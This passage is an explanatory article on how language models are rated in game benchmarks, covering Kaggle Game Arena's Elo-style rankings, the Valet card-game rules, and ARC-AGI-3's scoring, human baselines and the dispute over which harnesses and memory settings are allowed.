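- Poker, Bargaining and Dark Hex, where each player lacks some information. In Dark Hex, players build a path across a board without seeing the opponent's stones.
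- Word Association and the Coin Game, where each team consists of two copies of the same model.

The first player can have a large advantage. In Four in a Row, a first player who plays perfectly always wins, and in Dark Hex the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 games. Kaggle therefore has models play mirrored games, in which they swap sides and the random seed stays the same.

A full all-play-all schedule gets expensive as models join, since 39 models form 741 pairs. Kaggle now starts with a target for each pair, usually 20 games in each playing order, and lowers it once the results are clear. After each batch of games, a program calculates its confidence q that it has put the two models in the right order. Up to 95% confidence, the target stays at 20. Above that, the program keeps the fraction

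$$1 - \left(\frac{q-0.95}{0.05}\right)^3.$$

At 98% confidence, the fraction is 0.784 and the target falls from 20 games to 15. Models of similar strength therefore play nearly all of their planned games, while a very uneven pair stops early. This reduced the number of matches by about 62% and the cost from $3.8 million to $1.4 million, most of which was spent on poker.

Plomecka and colleagues tested the method by replaying it 200 times on the records of an earlier chess tournament, in which 18 models had played all 6,120 planned games. The scheduler used only 1,462 games on average and found the same top five every time, but it put the tournament's second-placed model first in 77.5% of the replays. The full tournament hadn't settled which of the two was better either, because they were only 6.7 rating points apart, with a margin of error of more than 60 points each way.

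### How an Elo rating works

In the Elo system, the difference between two players' ratings gives the expected result of a game. If A has rating R<sub>A</sub> and B has rating R<sub>B</sub>, A's expected score is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. After the game, A's rating changes by K(S − E<sub>A</sub>), where S is the actual score and K sets how quickly ratings move.

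Suppose A is rated 1,400, B is rated 1,600 and K is 32. A's expected score is 1/(1 + 10<sup>0.5</sup>), or 0.24. If A wins, its rating rises by 32 × 0.76, about 24 points, to 1,424, and B's falls to 1,576. If B wins, as expected, B gains only about 8 points and A loses the same number.

Game Arena uses the same curve but, like the PokéAgent Challenge, fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the results at once. It gives each of the ten games equal total weight. Otherwise poker, with 29,932 matches, would count more than three times as much as chess, with 8,838.

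| Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 416 to 432 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 354 to 368 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 349 to 364 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 306 to 321 |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 | 277 to 290 |

Carbon's 63-point lead over Argon corresponds to an expected score of 59%. The order of Argon and Fable 5.2 is uncertain. In the full list, the data clearly separate only 11 of the 38 pairs of neighbouring models.

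### When a single rating misleads

Ratings order players from weakest to strongest, but some sets of players have no such order. Suppose A beats B in 80% of their games, B beats C in 80% and C beats A in 80%, as in a noisy version of rock, paper, scissors. If all pairs play equally often, each player wins half of its games and all three get the same rating. The ratings imply that every match is even, which is wrong for all three pairs.

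Now suppose C's developer enters a second model, D, that plays exactly like C. A, B and C play as before, but A now usually loses to two opponents, and B usually beats two.

| Player | Overall win rate with three players | Overall win rate with four | Rating with four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | −53 |
| B | 50% | 60% | +53 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| D | | 50% | 0 |

B now leads A by 106 points, which implies that B would win 65% of their games, but it wins 20%. *Re-Evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* describes this sensitivity to near-duplicates in Elo-based systems that rank models on users' questions, and proposes ratings based on game theory instead. Game Arena's pool also contains closely related models, since 14 of its 39 models come from OpenAI and 12 from Anthropic.

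Even without an exact cycle, a rating that combines several games can hide large differences between them. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were rated 247 and 243 in Game Arena's first combined ranking. In direct play, Opus 5 won 170 times and Sol won 169, but their results were uneven within individual games.

| Game | Opus 5 wins | Draws | Sol wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Four in a Row | 8 | 0 | 2 |
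| Dots and Boxes | 28 | 0 | 8 |
| Lines of Action | 14 | 1 | 3 |
| Dark Hex | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| Coin Game | 7 | 26 | 7 |
| Chess | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Poker | 82 | 0 | 118 |
| Bargaining | 2 | 12 | 8 |

Someone choosing a model for negotiation would want the last row, not the combined rating.

Gemini 4 Carbon, the overall leader, came first in chess, checkers, Four in a Row and several other games, but last of 39 in Dots and Boxes. Its combined rating implies an expected score of 60% against Claude Fable 5.2, while the separate ratings for Dots and Boxes imply less than 1%. Carbon wrote about 46,000 tokens per turn in that game, more than twice as many as any other model. It may have run into a time or length limit rather than chosen bad moves, but the ratings don't show which happened.

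### Ratings move when the pool changes

GPT-5.5 fell from 311 to 284 between the first combined ranking and the November one, a drop much larger than the margin of error. Neither the model nor its harness had changed, but 16 new opponents had joined and Kaggle had retested eight older ones with an updated harness.

The eight retested models gained between 21 and 101 points. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, enough to raise its expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 64%. The smallest gains could come from the change of opponents, but the largest are probably due in large part to the harness. The harness can therefore affect a model's rating by more than the 63 points that separate first place from second.

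Even with the same pool, a rating depends on how often a model meets each opponent. When Plomecka and colleagues simulated removing a top-three model and adding it again, its rating was 61 to 71 points lower. The simulated scheduler had given it fewer games against much weaker opponents, which pulled its rating towards the middle.

They tried to keep ratings comparable over time by fixing the average rating of 15 models that had not changed. None of those 15 moved more than one place in their order. But Kaggle stopped scheduling three of them in October 2026, so models added later could not play those three.

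### The host as competitor

Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, calls Game Arena "independent", but Google has owned Kaggle since 2017 (Virtualization Review, 2025) and its models compete in the arena. They do well, which leads to headlines such as The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*.

The host can affect the result without cheating in any match, because it chooses the games, writes the prompts, and decides when to update a harness or retire a model. It presumably also knows which games are coming next, so its model developers could prepare earlier than their competitors.

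Several results count against the suspicion that Google has biased the test in its own favour. OpenAI won the first chess ranking, and Google's best model finished last in one of the ten games. Five of the eight models that gained from the new harness were Anthropic's, and only two were Google's. The same four models stay on top whichever of the ten games is left out, so Gemini's lead doesn't depend on including any one game.

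Open code lets competitors look for unfair prompts. Few outsiders could afford the $1.4 million needed to repeat the whole test, but rerunning a random sample of pairs would be easier. An outside group could also choose the next games, which would address a problem that published code and replays can't.

### Fixed opponents

A score against fixed opponents, which Volz and Naujoks recommended, doesn't depend on the pool, but it is useful only if the opponents' strength suits the models. *Can a Large Language Model play chess?* describes a test in which early language models failed to beat a player that moves at random. That test stops being informative once models win every game, and a test against a far stronger opponent is uninformative because models lose every game. Google wrote in 2025 that the chess program Stockfish would beat every leading language model "without a doubt", so they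 would all have scored zero against it.

Guertler, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *TextArena* for rating models against each other because such ratings have no upper limit. As long as the models differ in ability, some will win more often than others. But a relative rating can't show whether the whole field has improved. If every model became equally better at chess, their ratings would stay the same, while their win rates against a fixed opponent would rise.

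The two approaches work well together. If a chess arena included a random player and several versions of a chess program set to different strengths, researchers could compare each model's rating with those of opponents that never change. They could add a stronger version whenever models began to win every game. This is easier in chess than in Bargaining or Word Association, which have no standard programs of graded strength.

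Guertler and colleagues include people in the pool instead. Their platform began with 57 text games, and anyone can submit a model or play against one. By the time of the paper, it had rated 283 models using TrueSkill, a rating system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is and handles games with more than two players. All human players share a single entry called "Humanity". This entry gives readers a human baseline, but its strength depends on who visits the website. The results also partly reflect how well models understand the rules and the answer format. Some models revealed their secret cards or roles during play.

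In *CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025), each agent writes a program to play Gomoku, Texas Hold'em, chess or bridge, and the programs play a tournament. Each agent then receives all the programs and match records, revises its own program and enters it again, for four rounds in total. Finally, the programs from every round play one another. An agent's learning score is the average improvement of its later programs over its first one in these final matches.

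This design keeps opponents available even if a developer withdraws the language model that wrote them, because anyone who keeps a copy of a program can run it again years later. It also means that the test measures how well an agent writes a game-playing program, and an agent that writes an excellent chess program may be poor at choosing chess moves itself.

### Valet: one set of rules for 21 card games

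Testing against the same opponent is of little use if two research teams play different games under the same name. In *Valet*, Goadrich, Morenville and Piette (2026) found this problem in research on card games. Of the five software frameworks they compared, RLCard has ten card games, OpenSpiel 17, TAG 15, CardStock more than 70 and BSG four. No game is available in all five, and the rules often differ between frameworks that share a game.

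In Hearts, for example, players try to avoid taking certain cards, above all the queen of spades. Under the usual rules, each player passes three cards to another player before most rounds, so a good player can get rid of dangerous ones. Suppose one framework includes passing and another leaves it out. A program that chooses its passes well may win more often in the first, where the deal matters less. If one team reports a 40% win rate from the first framework and another reports 35% from the second, readers can't tell whether the first team's program is better.

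Valet fixes the rules and the number of players for 21 traditional games, including Hearts, Rummy, Agram (Niger) and Scarto (Italy). The table contrasts some of its choices with common alternatives.

| Game | Common alternative | Valet's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hearts | Players pass cards before play | No passing |
| Crazy Eights | A player may draw even with a playable card | A player with a playable card must play one |
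| Blackjack | A player may split a pair into two hands | No splitting |
| Euchre | If nobody chooses trumps, the next dealer deals again | The dealer has to choose |
| Rummy | Players reshuffle the discards when the deck runs out | The game ends |
| Goofspiel | Players discard a tied prize | The prize carries over to the next round |

Goadrich and colleagues wrote these rules in RECYCLE, a card game description language that CardStock can run directly. Developers of other frameworks can check their own versions against this code, which is more precise than an English rulebook, but they still have to translate it correctly.

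Most of the games last one round, whereas people often play several rounds until someone reaches a target score. Short games are simpler for a program, but the luck of the deal affects each result more, so researchers need more games to compare two players. Cribbage has two rounds so that each player gets the dealer's advantage once. Goadrich and colleagues also preferred simple games, so they left out bridge and Texas Hold'em, two of the games researchers study most. They replaced Texas Hold'em with Leduc Hold'em, a form of poker with a six-card deck.

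Valet compares its games by running each one 100 times with players who choose at random. Most games took between 10 and 100 decisions. Rummy and Skitgubbe took far longer, mainly because random players kept making moves that achieved nothing. Go Fish and President gave players many more options at each decision than most of the other games.

The team then ran each game another 100 times with a Monte Carlo Tree Search program playing first against random opponents. At each decision, the program generated ten possible arrangements of the hidden cards and searched for a good move in each. The program did better than a random player in every game except Cuckoo, where the first player may have little chance to use what it learns. Its advantage was largest in Rummy and very small in Go Fish and Crazy Eights.

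The researchers think the program did poorly in Go Fish because the card arrangements it generated ignored what earlier moves had revealed. A player who asks for kings must already hold one, but the program could generate a hand for that player without any. The program would look excellent in a paper that tested it only on Rummy, and barely better than chance in one that tested it only on Go Fish.

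All of these simulations ran in CardStock. They show that the 21 games make different demands, but they do not yet show that a program would get the same results in another framework with the same rules. Researchers could check this directly by running one program on Valet's version of Hearts in both CardStock and OpenSpiel, with the same deals, and comparing the scores.

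## ARC-AGI-3: the rules of a controlled comparison

Valet fixes the rules of traditional card games, but a language model's training data probably includes text about Hearts and Rummy. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark uses new games whose rules the player must discover. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, launched it on March 25, 2026, with strict conditions for testing models.

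### Unfamiliar games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's launch paper, describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. A player can choose from at most seven actions: five keys, an undo key and a click on a chosen cell. A separate reset command restarts the current level. The game waits for each action, so quick reactions don't help.

Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. In the game cd82, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to work out that the aim is to copy a pattern shown in the top left corner. Within six moves, Claude Opus 4.7 had discovered what both keys did, but it never worked out the aim, as ARC Prize reports in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

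The designers banned letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so that cultural knowledge would help little. They also tried to keep the games different from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

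ARC Prize replays recorded wins and losses to check that the same actions always lead to the same result. It also runs up to a million random actions to find crashes and levels that a player could win by luck. It allowed at most one lucky win in 10,000 attempts, but tolerated more on tutorial levels. On the first level of ls20, random play wins once in 355 attempts.

This leaves the games open to memorised solutions like the Brute's on Atari. ARC Prize published a program that scores 100% on every public game by repeating recorded human moves. ARC Prize keeps most of its games secret instead of adding randomness the way sticky actions do.

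### What secret games protect against

| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Anyone can play and study them |
| Semi-private | 55 | Official scores for commercial models |
| Fully private | 55 | A competition on Kaggle |

Secret games prevent a developer from memorising the solutions, but the developer can still train a model on thousands of imitations. ARC Prize believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In those benchmarks, a model must infer the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids. A model can invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on its successful reasoning.

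ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 on puzzles that represented colours as numbers. The model named the right colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. Gemini had evidently seen ARC puzzles in training, but the test doesn't show how much this exposure raised its score. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize therefore made the private games unlike the public ones, so that practising on imitations of the public games would help less.

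The semi-private games are not completely secret, because ARC Prize has to send their contents to a developer's servers to test its model. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires developers to agree not to retain this data. ARC Prize also leaves web search off and plans to release a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. The fully private games are more secure because competition entries run on Kaggle's computers without internet access. Models available only through a developer's API therefore can't play them, so the best-known models are tested on the semi-private games instead.

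### From action counts to a score

ARC Prize calls its score Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). It counts the actions that a player takes in the game and ignores the model's reasoning and any tool calls. Resetting a level counts as an action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve* (2026). If the human baseline for level l is h actions and the agent finishes it in a actions, the level score is

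$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right).$$

An unfinished level scores zero. For a finished level, the score squares the ratio of the baseline's actions to the agent's, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. This heavily penalises trial and error, which had done well in a preview competition in 2025. The winner, StochasticGoose, used a small network to predict which actions would change the screen, and explored until it happened to win levels.

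Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. For a game with n levels, of which the agent finishes the first k, the game score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right).$$

The first term is a ceiling that depends on how many levels the agent finished, and the second is the weighted average of the level scores. The table shows the calculation for an invented game with five levels.

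| Level (= weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (capped from 1.56) | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | 250, unfinished | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 6.46 and the weights add up to 15, so the game score is 43.1%. With perfect play on the first four levels, the agent could have scored at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The benchmark score is the plain average over all games. The launch paper also uses five levels in its explanation, but the public games have six to ten levels each, 183 levels in all.

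At launch, ARC Prize stopped an agent once it had used five times the human number of actions on a level, because a full test could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Under this rule, the agent in the example stops at 250 actions. Finishing level 5 on its last permitted action would have earned only 4% for that level, or 1.3 points of the game score. Being cut off on level 2 would have lowered the score far more, because the agent would never have reached levels 3 to 5, which carry 80% of the weight.

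### The cap of 1.15

The original cap was 1, so a player who was slow on one level could not score 100%, however well they played the others. ARC Prize raised the cap to 1.15 on April 14, 2026, so extra efficiency on one level can now make up for a weaker result on another. *Witness* (2026) points out that it still cannot make up for an unsolved level.

With the new cap, it matters whether the scoring program caps the ratio before or after squaring it. The formula in the launch paper caps first, which made no difference when the cap was 1. Replacing 1 with 1.15 in that formula would let a level score 1.15², or 1.3225. Suppose an agent earns the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game. If the maximum is 1.15, the agent can use about 20% more actions than the human baseline on the last level and still score 100% for the game. If it were 1.3225, the agent could use 68% more.

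ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives 1.15 as the maximum score for a level. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) describes the official scoring code as squaring first and capping afterwards, and *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scorer, gives the same formula. Because the cap applies after squaring, an agent reaches the 1.15 maximum by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

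Scores from different months may not be comparable. ARC Prize added the square and the level weights to its code on March 9, about two weeks before the launch. According to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, on the day it raised the cap, it also changed the human baseline and released new versions of 15 public games. The baselines for those 15 games rose by 11.3% in total, according to *Workspace Optimization*. ARC Prize put the effect of its scoring changes at about half a percentage point. That is small compared with a human score, but every leading model scored below half a point at launch.

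### Which humans set the baseline

ARC Prize tested members of the public in San Francisco and paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Each person had one attempt at a game they had never seen, with a limit of 30 minutes.

The baseline for each level was originally the second-lowest number of actions among the people tested. In April, it changed to the median player's number of actions. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the second-best result partly reflected luck, because on at least one level an early choice made without enough information could put the lowest action count out of reach.

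This "median" is the upper median under the scoring rules, which means third place if either four or five people complete a level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that the median includes only people who completed the level. However, ARC Prize's instructions for building new games call the baseline figures "average action counts".

If ten testers complete a level, the change moves the baseline from second place to sixth, which is much easier to match. But if only two or three complete it, the upper median is still second place. This was the case in five of the 25 public games for the last level, which carries the most weight.

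The baseline also leaves out people who failed, which makes it more demanding than the phrase "median human" suggests. ARC Prize published 342 human attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) solved the whole game. All ten testers finished r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. Unfinished levels score zero and the square penalises slow players, so an average person scores well below 100%. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average tester scored 48%.

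ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished each one. The launch paper compared this figure with model scores below 1%, although the two numbers measure different things. momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, called the comparison "basically p-hacking", or choosing the analysis to get the desired result. Correcting the mismatch would not have changed the conclusion in March 2026, because the best model's official score was 0.37%, far below 48%. Those two figures come from different sets of games, but a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

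ARC Prize states that people and models received identical information. However, people saw a coloured picture, while models received the grid as text. In Canaan and colleagues' terms, the two sides had unequal input.

### The rule against harnesses

In official tests at launch, ARC Prize used the same short prompt to tell every model that it was playing a game, that it should try to win, and how to reply with an action. ARC Prize provided no tools and described the test as having no harness, although some software still had to pass screens and actions between the game and the model. ARC Prize now calls that software the Standard harness.

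| Model | Official score at launch |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% |

ARC Prize wanted to measure how well a model handles problems that nobody has prepared it for. A custom harness can contain a person's insights into the games, and the score then partly measures that person's intelligence. This is true whether the harness was written for particular public games or for ARC-AGI-3 games in general.

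To support the rule, ARC Prize reported an experiment in which researchers built harnesses while they knew only three of the public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33). A team at Duke University built one that let the model run Python code to search and process the record of its earlier moves. ARC Prize then tried the harnesses on all 25 public games. On a variant of TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the Duke harness and 97.1% with it. On BP35, it scored 0.0% either way.

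These two results don't support ARC Prize's conclusion that the gains from such harnesses don't carry over from seen games to unseen ones. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers knew, so the 97.1% appears to be a success on an unseen game. BP35 may be harder, since two of 14 people finished it, while six of 12 finished TR87. Two extreme cases are also a poor guide to the average. A more useful comparison would list the scores with and without the harness for all 22 unseen games.

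The competition on the secret games gives further reason to doubt the conclusion. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its first milestone prize to The Duck, a Tufa Labs system in which a small open model plays by writing and running Python. ARC Prize described the system as similar to the Duke harness, so this approach worked at least well enough on the secret games to beat the other entries.

ARC Prize also took the TR87 result as proof that reading the grid is not what holds models back. But the Duke harness let the model process the grid with code, which could have made up for poor perception. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that perception matters more than planning in these games.

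ARC Prize's experiment justifies keeping tailored harnesses out of a ranking of models, since one of them added 97 points to a game score. It doesn't justify excluding every harness feature, because it did not separately test features that many products use whatever the task, such as summarising a long history or letting a model keep its earlier reasoning.

Researchers can check whether a harness is general by trying it on unrelated tasks. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compares harness designs on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, 106 maze targets and 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A feature that helps in all three is probably general, while one that helps only in ARC-AGI-3 may be tailored to it.

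ARC Prize expects the best general harness ideas to end up inside developers' own systems, as step-by-step reasoning did. It also acknowledges that a model may already be using tools behind its API, where testers can't see them. Under the launch rule, a developer could run a program behind its API to summarise the model's history, but a tester couldn't run the same program. The rule is easy to enforce, but it doesn't separate a model's general ability from the engineering around it. ARC Prize later added a second, separately labelled condition, the Provider Adapter, which uses the developer's own memory features.

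ARC Prize lists results from custom harnesses separately, on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. The ARC-AGI-3 scores there are self-reported and come from the public games, on which one entry reached 100%. ARC Prize warns against treating such scores as evidence of general intelligence.

### What outsiders can check

ARC Prize publishes the testing code, the settings for each model, the cost of each test and replays of the games. The code also specifies details that many reports leave out. For example, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* explains that a model gets another try if it returns a badly structured answer. The scoring rules don't count these retries as actions.

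Readers can use the published details to explain a score as well as check it. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions and scored 2.04% for the game. The game has seven levels, so the first carries 1/28 of the weight. The level score was therefore about 57%, which implies a human baseline of about 28 actions. The replay and the model's reasoning also show that Opus had misunderstood the game. It believed that clicking teleported its character, and acting on that belief happened to work on level 1 but left it stuck on level 2.

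This kind of checking has limits. In the standard test, GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning, so ARC Prize had to run it again in a special mode to study its mistakes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* notes that results for individual games are available only for the public set. Outsiders see only a total for the secret games that determine the official score, and they can't rerun the test on those games.

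Readers therefore have to trust ARC Prize, which takes several steps to earn that trust. Unlike the host of Kaggle Game Arena, it has no model in the ranking. It accepts money from AI laboratories, five of which became sponsors in November 2025. However, it discloses its donors and promises that they will have no influence and no access to the secret games. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a laboratory must stay out of decisions about its results. Three academics, Todd Gureckis, Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra, review the testing methods but not individual results.

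ARC Prize doesn't always follow its own policy of limiting the cost of a test to $10,000. The 12 results it published for GPT-6 Astra cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each. Each official score also comes from a single run, so the gap of 0.01 percentage points between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 at launch doesn't show which model is better.

### Are the public games easier or harder?

In the launch paper, ARC Prize called the public games "materially easier" than the private ones. But in its current testing policy, it says that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones and that models should score higher on the semi-private set.

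ARC Prize gives no reason for the reversal. Results from stronger models may have changed its view, or one of the statements may be a mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and has an official score of 7.8%, which fits the original description, but results from one model aren't enough to confirm it.

The policy also contradicts itself on this point. ARC Prize treats a narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores as a possible sign that the semi-private games have leaked. That makes sense if models normally score higher on the public games, because a leak would raise their semi-private scores towards the public ones. If the semi-private scores are already higher, a leak would widen the gap.

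ARC Prize also uses this gap to decide which community entries to verify. For ARC-AGI-3, the public and semi-private scores must be within 15 percentage points of each other. This rule excludes very little at low scores, since an entry with 14% on the public games and 0% on the semi-private ones would meet it. ARC Prize could show whether the two sets are equally difficult by publishing how often people finished the games in each, without revealing how to solve them.

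## ARC-AGI-3: the dispute over memory settings

Official scores on ARC-AGI-3 were very low at first. On the semi-private games, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize. Around the start of June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 set a record of 1.5%, announced in ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8% on July 9, and Claude Opus 5 to 30.2% on July 24. Five days later, OpenAI argued that the official harness had lowered Sol's score.

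### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had found the 7.8% puzzling, because Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed and solved open problems in mathematics. Its researchers looked at Sol's attempts and saw that the model thought for a long time before each action but made little progress. They traced this to two features of the official harness.

The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The conversation still included Sol's earlier moves and the brief notes it had written alongside them, but not the plans and conclusions behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the conversation could hold at most about 42 screens.

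OpenAI rebuilt the harness with two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning available from one action to the next, and compaction replaces a long history with a summary. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many output tokens. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness.

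This was close to a controlled comparison, since the model and the games stayed the same. OpenAI doesn't state how many runs it made, but the gain is probably too large to be luck. If a game's score typically varied by 30 points between runs, the difference between two runs of 25 games would have a standard error of about 8.5 points, and the gain was 25 points. However, OpenAI published no separate scores for the two settings, so we can't tell how much each contributed. It also set the limit at 175,000 tokens instead of characters, though it says the two are nearly equal here because most of the text is grids with one token per character.

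### Both settings in a short game

Suppose an invented game shows a blue square, a grey block, a red tile and a closed door. The model makes four moves.

| Move | What happens | What the model concludes privately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Key 3 moves the blue square left. | The blue square is the player. |
| 2 | Key 3 moves it onto the red tile, and the door opens. | The tile controls the door. |
| 3 | Key 4 moves it off the tile, and the door closes. | Something has to stay on the tile. |
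| 4 | Key 1 moves it up, next to the grey block. | The block could hold the door open. |

Under the official harness, the model begins its fifth move with the screens, the keys it pressed and any notes it wrote. If it wrote none, it has to compare the screens and work out the tile's purpose again. With retained reasoning, it already has the plan and can start pushing the block. This explains how Sol could play better while writing much less.

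Now suppose the context has room for only three screens. After the fifth move, the harness deletes the screen from move 2, the only one that showed the door open. Retaining the reasoning would not be enough, because it also takes up space and the harness would eventually have to delete the old parts. With compaction, a short summary replaces the deleted part: key 3 is left, key 4 is right, the door stays open while something stands on the red tile, and the next step is to push the block there. A bad summary could still leave out a detail needed to solve the puzzle.

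Forgetting also lowers the score directly, because ARC Prize's scoring rule heavily penalises the extra actions a model spends on rediscovering the tile.

### Sol's 38.3% against Opus 5's 30.2%

News reports soon compared OpenAI's new figure with Anthropic's record. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* presented OpenAI's 38.3% as beating Anthropic's 30.2%, though it noted that OpenAI had not used the official test environment. The two tests also used different games.

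| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 38.3% | 30.2% |
| Games | 25 public | 55 semi-private |
| Harness | OpenAI's | ARC Prize's |
| Reasoning effort | max | high |
| Tester | OpenAI | ARC Prize |

The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Opus 5 might have done better at the maximum setting, but ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that there was only time to test the model at high effort.

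The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the semi-private games under the official harness, while Sol scored 7.8%. If OpenAI's settings had multiplied Sol's score by the same factor as on the public games, Sol would have scored about 22%. If they had added the same 25 points as on the public games, it would have scored about 33%. Opus 5's score lies between these estimates, so the published figures don't show which model would have won.

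Even the official comparison was disputed. According to The Decoder, the disagreement was over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered. If so, Opus 5 may have had memory features that Sol did not. ARC Prize answered that its official scores use a standardized approach without provider-specific settings.

### General settings and tailored harnesses

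François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, responded that official tests do not allow harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He said general API settings are acceptable if nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every API user can turn them on. He granted that different settings for different providers create "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

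Retained reasoning and compaction meet both of Chollet's conditions. Schema, a harness announced the same month, shows how well a system can score when it does not have to meet them. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the model writes the rules of each game as a program, checks the program's predictions against what happens, and plans its moves inside the program.

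| GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.4% |

The last figure is somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues ran Sol at its second-highest effort, then used maximum effort to repeat every game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. They used a similar rule to reach 99% with two Claude models, running Opus 4.8 first and then Fable 5 on the games that went badly. Still, a second attempt at some games can't explain most of the rise from 13% to 95%.

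In August, NVIDIA's AVO agent reached 100% on the public games with Claude Opus 5. Opus 5's official score of 30.2% comes from the semi-private games, so the difference between the two scores does not measure the effect of NVIDIA's harness alone.

Another harness, PRO-LONG, keeps the full history in a log outside the model's context. In a version built by Strands Agents, an agent toolkit, the agent writes its planned actions to one file, and a separate program carries them out and records the results in another. The agent can then retrieve only the parts of the record it needs. According to Strands Agents, the harness in the original PRO-LONG research scored similarly to Schema and another specialised harness while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens.

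ARC Prize also tested OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in PRO-LONG, where the model could run its own code. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat, predict the guards' patrols, and check its predictions against the game. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

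Extra software doesn't guarantee a high score. According to the ARC Prize community leaderboard, ARC Prize's adaptation of OpenClaw, a harness with memory and code execution, scored 5.2% on the public games in May for $2,912. Continual Harness, which revises its own instructions as it plays, scored 20.5% in June for $774. These results don't show which harness is better unless both used equally good models.

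Chollet's rule is easy to apply to Schema and to compaction, but other cases are harder. Strands Agents used a general toolkit, but someone had to write the instructions and the program that connected it to the games. A developer could use its ARC-AGI-3 score to guide improvements to its compaction, then offer the result to every customer. Outsiders can't observe why a developer built a feature, so a test on unrelated tasks is better evidence that the feature is general.

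### Two labelled conditions

In early September, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra under two conditions. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's context management, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize can't read the reasoning the adapter preserves.

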